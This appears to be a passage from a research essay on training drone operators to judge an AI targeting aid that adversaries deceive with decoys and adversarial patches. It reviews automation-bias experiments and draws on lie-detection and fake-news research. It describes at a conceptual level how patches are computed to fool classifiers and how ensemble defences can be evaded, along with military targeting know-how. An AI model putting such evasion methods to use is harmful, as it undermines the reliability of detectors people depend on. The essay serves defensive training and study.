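Cassani and colleagues favour teams of people and software, mainly because of what users told them in trials with military, police and news organisations. Early versions of the software combined the results of several detectors into a single confidence score, which confused users, especially when the detectors disagreed. Users preferred to see each result separately with an explanation, even if the results conflicted. An aid that merges its sensor readings into one box labelled "launcher, 0.8" may likewise hide that the camera detects a launcher and the heat sensor does not, which is what an operator most needs to know. The trials support displaying results separately,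 but they do not establish that teams are more accurate than software alone.

The paper also proposes training in which instructors insert manipulated video into a simulated surveillance feed, and trainees have to spot it and decide under pressure how far to rely on each detector. It suggests measuring how often teams correct the software's errors and how well their confidence matches their accuracy. It does not report a test of this training.

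If attacks were rare, most alerts from even a good automatic detector would be false, so operators would still need to check them. Suppose 1% of vehicles have a patch, and the detector catches 90% of those and raises false alarms on 5% of the rest. Among 1,000 vehicles, it would raise about 59 alerts, of which nine would be correct. An operator who believed every alert would wrongly treat about 50 vehicles as patched, but examining 59 vehicles is much easier than examining 1,000.

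Song and colleagues designed a defence that makes several altered copies of a classifier and retrains each one. An image computed to mislead the original still misled a new model 7% to 17% of the time, but the misled models tended to give unpredictable answers. If the copies disagree enough, the system treats the image as an attack and can ask a person to classify it. The same should work for many patches, although an adversary could try to compute one that misleads all the copies, just as MEC-Patch was designed to mislead daylight and heat cameras together. But the copies would probably all give a good wooden launcher the same wrong label, because they have all learned from pictures of real launchers, and the system would then not ask the operator.

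## Does practice with a deceived aid lower trust in a sound one?

Operators who know how to check a mark still have to decide when to do it. Trainers can encourage checking by letting the aid fail during practice, as it does when an opposing force deceives it, but operators may then doubt the aid when it is right. The closest experiments used ordinary failures, without an enemy or weapons.

### What people learn from an aid that fails

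Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey (2008), in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, asked 24 engineering students to supervise the air supply of a simulated space cabin, and analysed the results of 23. When a valve leaked or a sensor broke, an aid normally raised an alarm, named the fault and suggested a repair. Students could check the aid against tank levels, gas flows and graphs, but had to click on each reading to see it. The aid could miss a fault, as a targeting aid can miss a camouflaged vehicle, or name the wrong one, as a targeting aid can mark a dummy as a launcher.

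The experimenters warned all the students that the aid might fail and told them to cross-check it. For half of them, the aid missed two of ten faults during practice, and they received feedback on how many faults they had detected themselves. The others practised with an aid that made no mistakes. In the 100-minute test that followed, the aid missed the tenth and thirteenth faults and gave a wrong diagnosis for the fourteenth.

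| Error in the test | Practised with missed alarms | Only warned |
|---|---|---|
| Overlooked the first fault the aid missed | 18% | 80% |
| Overlooked the second fault the aid missed | 18% | 22% |
| Accepted the wrong diagnosis | about 74% | about 74% |

Students who had experienced missed alarms also opened more readings while the aid was silent, about 19 a minute compared with 14. The warning alone did little, since most students who had received only a warning overlooked the first fault the aid missed. After that failure, they did almost as well as the others. Students who practised therefore learned the lesson earlier, which matters if the first failure in the field is a launcher that nobody sees. However, the groups were very small, and the percentages for the first missed fault correspond to about two people out of 11 and eight out of 10.

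Practice with missed alarms did not make students less likely to accept a wrong diagnosis. Bahner and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by Manzey, Bahner and Hüper with the opposite result. Participants who received wrong diagnoses during practice later checked the aid's diagnoses more thoroughly, but did not check more while it was silent. These results suggest that practice at finding hidden vehicles may not protect operators against decoys, and that practice with decoys may not make them search where the aid shows nothing. Diagnosing a spacecraft valve is very different from recognising a plywood launcher as a decoy, but the two habits also differ for a drone crew, because checking a detection starts with a box on the screen and searching for a missed vehicle does not.

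A journal article by Bahner, Hüper and Manzey, also from 2008, supports practice with wrong diagnoses, although it may describe the same participants as the earlier experiment. Exposure to rare failures made people check the aid more but did not eliminate the risk of following it when it was wrong. *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012) reports that 21% of the participants accepted the wrong diagnosis. That is far below the 74% in the experiment with missed alarms, but practice cannot explain the whole difference, because the 21% includes people who had only received a warning. The results evidently depend heavily on the details of the task, so trainers should not expect either figure to apply to drone crews.

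### How long one failure lasts

A failure can change people's behaviour even outside a formal course. *Misuse of automation* (Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey, 2010) used the same spacecraft with 88 students. For half of them, the aid gave a wrong diagnosis at the start of the session, then five or 20 correct ones, and finally another wrong one. The other half had the same session without the early failure.

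At the end, nine of the 44 students who had not seen an early failure accepted the wrong diagnosis, as did two of the 44 who had. With one more error among those who had seen a failure, the difference would not have been statistically significant by the same test. A long run of correct diagnoses did not clearly make students careless. Among those who had seen no failure, six of 22 accepted the wrong diagnosis after five correct ones, and three of 22 did so after 20.

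Students' trust fell sharply after the early failure, and Reichenbach and colleagues estimate that it took about 20 correct diagnoses to make up for one wrong one. Even then, their trust ratings did not quite reach those of students who had seen no failure. Checking did not decline as trust returned. Students who had seen the early failure opened 97.4% of the readings they needed throughout the session, compared with 92.0% for the rest.

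If drone crews reacted the same way, their trust would hardly recover during an exercise in which one mark in ten was a decoy and they discovered every decoy, because they would see only about nine correct marks between failures. Their trust might recover during normal duty while the habit of checking remained, which would be a good result for a course. But the experiment took about two hours, so it cannot show whether the habit would last for weeks.

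Making people open the right images is also not quite enough. Of the 11 students who accepted the final wrong diagnosis, five had opened every reading that would have exposed it. Four of those five could not correctly recall what they had seen, and three said that the nitrogen flow was normal when it was much too low. Only one knew that the evidence contradicted the aid and followed the aid anyway. An exercise log of which operators opened the thermal image will therefore include some who looked at a cold engine without registering that it was cold. Instructors can identify these operators by asking for the reason for each decision, as the *PLA Daily* commentary recommended for officers.

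These results seem to contradict *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010). That review of earlier experiments concludes that automation bias, the tendency to follow an aid too readily, affects both novices and experts and "cannot be prevented by training or instructions". Manzey also co-authored the studies in which failure practice helped.

The experiments contradict the review less than they seem to. Both are consistent with its finding on instructions, since students who had only been warned still made many errors. Practice with failures made some errors less common but did not eliminate them. The review also finds that people monitor an aid less carefully when other tasks compete for their attention, and practice does not give a crew more time. In Daly's Air Force experiment, people who distrusted the aid used it more when they were busy.

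The effect of a wrong output depends partly on how far the aid directs people's actions. Manzey and colleagues describe an experiment by Sarter and Schroeder in which pilots dealt with ice on an aircraft. One aid identified where the ice was, and another also recommended what to do. Both helped when they were right. When they were wrong, pilots did worse than with no aid, even though the aircraft's movement contradicted the aid, and the harm was greater when the aid had recommended an action. A box labelled "launcher" leaves the operator more to decide than a message recommending a strike, so practising with one display's failures may not prepare operators for the other's.

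### Doubt that leads to a check

The published results from these spacecraft experiments do not show how often people rejected a correct diagnosis. Students in the experiment by Reichenbach and colleagues could veto the aid, but the paper reports only their responses to wrong diagnoses. The results therefore cannot be used to calculate *d′* or *c*, or to determine whether practice with aid failures made people reject good advice.

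There is some reason to think that seeing the aid fail early did not lower students' trust in it. Students could check most diagnoses by opening two to four readings, and those who did so properly usually knew whether the aid was right. Students who had seen an early failure opened more readings but took no longer to decide. Since they could resolve their doubts easily, they had little reason to reject a diagnosis merely because the aid had once been wrong.

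Daly's participants had no such check, and many of those who had read about an attack directed the fighters by hand instead. The two situations differ in other ways, including the mention of an enemy, but the comparison suggests that doubt is least harmful when people can settle it quickly and reliably.

An operator looking at a possible launcher can use a thermal image for that check, unless the adversary has heated the dummy. The same failure practice could therefore increase sensitivity against cold dummies but only lower the criterion against heated ones, which is another reason to score the two separately.

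### Can distrust spread to another aid?

A drone crew may use several learned classifiers at once, for example one for daylight video and another for thermal images. If an adversary deceives only the daylight classifier, the crew should become more careful with that classifier's marks and treat the thermal classifier's marks as before. Researchers call this component-specific trust. With system-wide trust, people treat all the aids as one system, so a faulty aid also lowers their trust in a sound one.

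Keller and Rice (2010), in *System-Wide versus Component-Specific Trust Using Multiple Aids*, tested this in a simulated flight task. People steered while monitoring several gauges, each with its own aid. They treated a perfectly reliable aid much like an unreliable one beside it. Bahner and colleagues note that Muir and Moray (1996) also found that distrust spread between separate functions of a system.

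In the spacecraft experiments, by contrast, students who had learned that the alarm could fail watched more carefully for missed faults but checked the diagnoses no more than anyone else. The alarm and the diagnoses were functions of the same aid, which should have made it easy for distrust to spread. In the digit-search experiment by Wiczorek and her colleagues, distrust spread in only one direction, from the "threat" cue to the "no threat" cue.

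One possible explanation is that people judge aids separately when the aids do visibly different jobs. An alarm and a diagnosis appear at different moments and call for different actions, whereas the aids on neighbouring gauges do the same kind of job. If this is right, operators who lose trust in one classifier would be especially likely to lose trust in another that draws identical boxes on the same screen. Showing daylight and thermal marks in different forms might prevent this, though nobody has tested the idea with targeting aids.

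An exercise could directly measure how far distrust of one aid spreads to another. The opposing force would deceive the daylight classifier for one group of operators but not for another. Both groups would then judge the same set of correct marks from the thermal aid. If the first group rejects more of them, deceiving the daylight classifier has also lowered trust in the thermal aid.

People can also lose too much trust in a single aid. Dzindolet, Peterson and colleagues (2003), in *The role of trust in automation reliance*, had people search pictures of terrain for camouflaged soldiers with an automated detector. Participants initially considered the detector trustworthy. After seeing it make errors, they distrusted even a reliable detector, unless the researchers had explained why it might err.

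That explanation restored trust even when trust in the detector was unwarranted. A lecture on how patches mislead a classifier could also make a crew feel that it understands the aid's mistakes and can accept everything else. A useful explanation must tell operators which marks to doubt, for example by warning that the aid can mistake a cold copy of a launcher for a real one. Telling them only that the aid is sensitive to patterns gives them nothing to check.

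### Training people to catch liars and false news

Lie-detection courses face the same problem as decoy exercises, because a trainee can catch more liars by calling more people liars. Meissner and Kassin (2002), in *"He's guilty!"*, used signal detection theory to compare earlier experiments on training and on police experience. Training and experience both made people more inclined to judge a statement deceptive, but neither made them better at telling lies from truths.

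Later evidence is more encouraging. *Does Training Improve the Detection of Deception?* (Hauch, Sporer and colleagues) combined 30 comparisons of trained and untrained people and found a modest overall improvement from training. Where studies reported lies and truths separately, training made people better at recognising lies and left them about as good at recognising truths, the pattern a rise in sensitivity would produce. The gains were larger when training focused on what people said, and small when it focused on nonverbal behaviour.

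This difference matters for decoys because what someone says can be better evidence of lying than a nervous gesture, which an honest person may show too. Teaching operators to reject anything odd resembles the weaker kind of training, while teaching them to check for something that a real launcher nearly always has and a dummy usually lacks resembles the stronger kind. But the parallel ends there, because operators cannot question a launcher.

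Misinformation games offer a closer parallel to exercises with an opposing force, because players learn the tricks by using them. In *Bad News*, the player builds an audience by publishing manipulative posts. Modirrousta-Galian and Higham (2023), in *Gamified Inoculation Interventions Do Not Improve Discrimination Between True and Fake News*, reanalysed five experiments on *Bad News* and *Go Viral!*, a similar game. When the true and false items were comparable, players became no better at telling them apart, but they became more likely to call any item false, including true ones.

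Earlier analyses compared players' average ratings before and after the game. Players rated false items as less reliable afterwards, so the games appeared to work. Modirrousta-Galian and Higham looked at how correct and incorrect judgements changed together across the full range of ratings, which separates the ability to tell true items from false ones from general suspicion. *Re-examining the bad news game* supports the same conclusion.

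One response has been to add practice with feedback to the game. *Feedback exercises boost discernment of misinformation for gamified inoculation interventions* (Leder et al., 2024) reports that players were better at telling misinformation from reliable information when they also practised on examples and learned whether they had been right. Feedback was also part of the training that taught people to find camouflaged objects and recognise vehicles by their heat. Operators who only play the opposing force for a day would learn how to build a decoy, but they may need to judge many real and dummy launchers, and have their mistakes corrected, before they can recognise one.

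Readers of headlines usually see only a few words and cannot check them during the test, so their task is most like judging a good dummy from a single picture. An operator with a second sensor has a better chance of becoming more sensitive if the course includes practice with it. Instructors could also use the debrief to tell trainees about their own bias, as in Blair's work on lie detection.

### Some operators already distrust the aid

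Practice with a failing aid makes the most sense if operators start out trusting the aid too much. Two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel suggest that many may not. For these experiments, Yahli Shereshevsky, Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross built a close replica of a real military AI system that supports targeting decisions. They report the results in *Black Box Warfare* (*Journal of Conflict Resolution*, 2026).

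The abstract, reproduced in *AI for Military Support* (Schneier, 2026), reports strong evidence of algorithmic aversion, a reluctance to follow a machine's advice. In *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (Shereshevsky, 2026), one of the researchers explains that participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than from the AI system. The difference was largest when the strike would cause a lot of collateral damage. The team found no evidence of automation bias.

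More detailed information removed the difference between the human and machine sources. The abstract also says that features explaining the system's output encouraged people to evaluate it more thoughtfully. Neither the abstract nor Shereshevsky's essay reports how often people accepted wrong recommendations or rejected right ones, so these summaries do not show whether people who approved more strikes were also better at telling right recommendations from wrong ones. An explanation could also make a decoy more convincing, for example by citing the shape and position of a plywood launcher as reasons to trust the system's mark on it.

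The experiment's findings can be applied to targeting aids only with some caution. Its participants judged whether to approve a strike, which involves more than recognising an object, and no enemy was trying to mislead the system. The project's web page, the University of Haifa's *The Use of Military AI Tools vs. “Traditional” Decision-Making in Targeting Processes*, describes it as an experimental survey, and people may be more careful when answering researchers than when working through targets at night. Shereshevsky stresses that this is one study with clear limits. But it is far larger than any of the experiments on failure practice, and its participants were military personnel rather than engineering students.

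A study from the Australian Army Research Centre gives another reason not to assume that operators trust an aid too much. People in the study made decisions about lethal force in realistic simulations, and the results suggested that people may sometimes ignore an AI aid's data entirely. A decoy that deceived only the aid would not mislead an operator who did this, but the operator would also gain nothing from the aid's correct marks.

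US Army officer cadets also followed wrong advice less often than civilians did. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared 236 cadets at West Point with 702 members of the public of similar age who had attended university. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile from the shape of its wings and tail. They then received advice from an algorithm or a human analyst and could change their answer.

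When the algorithm was wrong and the aircraft's features were visible, cadets had an estimated 8% chance of following it and the public about 18%, after adjusting for differences such as practice scores and experience with AI. Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education may explain the gap but acknowledge that the experiment cannot prove it. The cadets had also identified 77% of the aircraft correctly during practice, compared with 52% for the public, and they took the test three years later.

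The paper also reports that cadets rejected correct advice from the algorithm in 44% of trials, almost the same as the public's 45%. This figure is a poor measure of aversion. Each cadet did five easier trials, and four of the nine experimental conditions involved an algorithm, so there should be about 524 easier trials with an algorithm. The paper counts 516, so it seems to have included trials in which the algorithm agreed with the cadet's first answer. A cadet who was right, saw the algorithm agree and kept the answer would then have counted as rejecting its advice.

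In the same experiment, cadets changed their answer in 8.5% of cases when they read that the adviser had undergone extensive testing, and in 4.6% when they read that testing was still under way. The researchers had assigned both the description and the correctness of the advice at random, so the two were unrelated. A sentence about testing therefore changed how much cadets trusted the adviser, much as a paragraph about an attack lowered trust among Daly's participants. What instructors say about the aid could likewise make operators more or less suspicious of it before the first decoy appears.

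### The same course, two operators

An invented example shows why an operator's initial trust in the aid matters. Two operators each judge 200 marks, of which 20 are deceived. They are equally good at telling deceived marks from sound ones, with a *d′* of about 1.1, but one trusts the aid heavily and the other is sceptical. Both take a course that makes them more suspicious by the same amount but teaches them nothing about decoys. Suppose accepting a deceived mark is nine times as harmful as rejecting a sound one.

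| | Deceived marks rejected | Sound marks rejected | Total harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trusting operator, before | 7 of 20 | 11 of 180 | 128 |
| Trusting operator, after | 13 of 20 | 41 of 180 | 104 |
| Sceptical operator, before | 14 of 20 | 52 of 180 | 106 |
| Sceptical operator, after | 18 of 20 | 108 of 180 | 126 |

The course reduces the harm from the trusting operator's mistakes but increases the harm from the sceptical operator's mistakes. Average harm across the two falls only from 117 to 115, so the course would appear to have hardly any effect if results were reported only for the whole class. If the two kinds of mistake were equally harmful, the course would make both operators perform worse.

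A pre-test can show which operators need which training. Operators who accept nearly every mark may benefit from seeing the aid fail a few times early on, while those who already reject a quarter of the sound marks need practice in confirming good ones, perhaps with a thermal image that shows a warm engine where they suspected a dummy. Both groups need to learn the clues that distinguish sound marks from false ones, because only getting better at telling them apart can reduce wrong acceptances without adding wrong rejections, or the reverse.

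The same person may also be trusting in one situation and sceptical in another. In the Israeli experiments, reluctance to follow the machine depended on the person, the perceived stakes and the information on the display. An operator might accept every mark in an empty field but doubt every mark beside a village. If the decoys in an exercise all stand near houses, the training will make this operator more suspicious there and leave their habits in open country unchanged. The pre-test therefore needs sound and deceived marks in both settings.

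### When distrust is the adversary's aim

An adversary can also benefit from suspicion without hiding anything. After the course in the example, the sceptical operator catches four more deceived marks than before but also rejects 56 more sound ones. If the deceived marks are dummies and the sound ones are real launchers, the adversary loses the benefit of four dummies, but 56 more launchers escape attack, at least until somebody else finds them.

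A decoy may therefore work even when the operator recognises it. A crude dummy that the aid marks and the operator quickly spots as fake draws no fire, but it shows the operator that the aid can be wrong. In the spacecraft experiments, one such error outweighed many correct diagnoses in people's ratings of trust. If operators responded by rejecting later marks, a few cheap dummies in plain view could protect the real launchers better than an elaborate one.

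The adversary could benefit even if the operators responded sensibly. At the invented rates used for the thermal and track checks, the full procedure takes an average of about 13 seconds per mark, so checking 100 marks would occupy one operator for more than 20 minutes. Some real launchers could fire and leave in that time. The operator makes fewer mistakes but has time to attack fewer targets.

The accounts of decoys in Ukraine and in the Chinese exercises describe tricks meant to be believed, so they provide no direct evidence that an armed force has tried to create general distrust. Langhals mentioned the idea as early as 2001, in his Air Force thesis. Such a strategy would be hard to control, because the adversary cannot see whether operators are rejecting correct marks or have not noticed the targets. If the aid is poor, distrust may even help the operators, since they would do better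 without it, as in the model by Fan and his colleagues.

Exercise staff can let the opposing force try this strategy by awarding it points for every real launcher that operators wrongly reject, as well as for every dummy they attack. The opposing force might then place three obvious dummies early on the flight route and its real launchers farther along. The debrief would need to show each real launcher that operators rejected, with the thermal image that could have confirmed it, because operators who see only the dummies they caught would reasonably conclude that they should be more suspicious.
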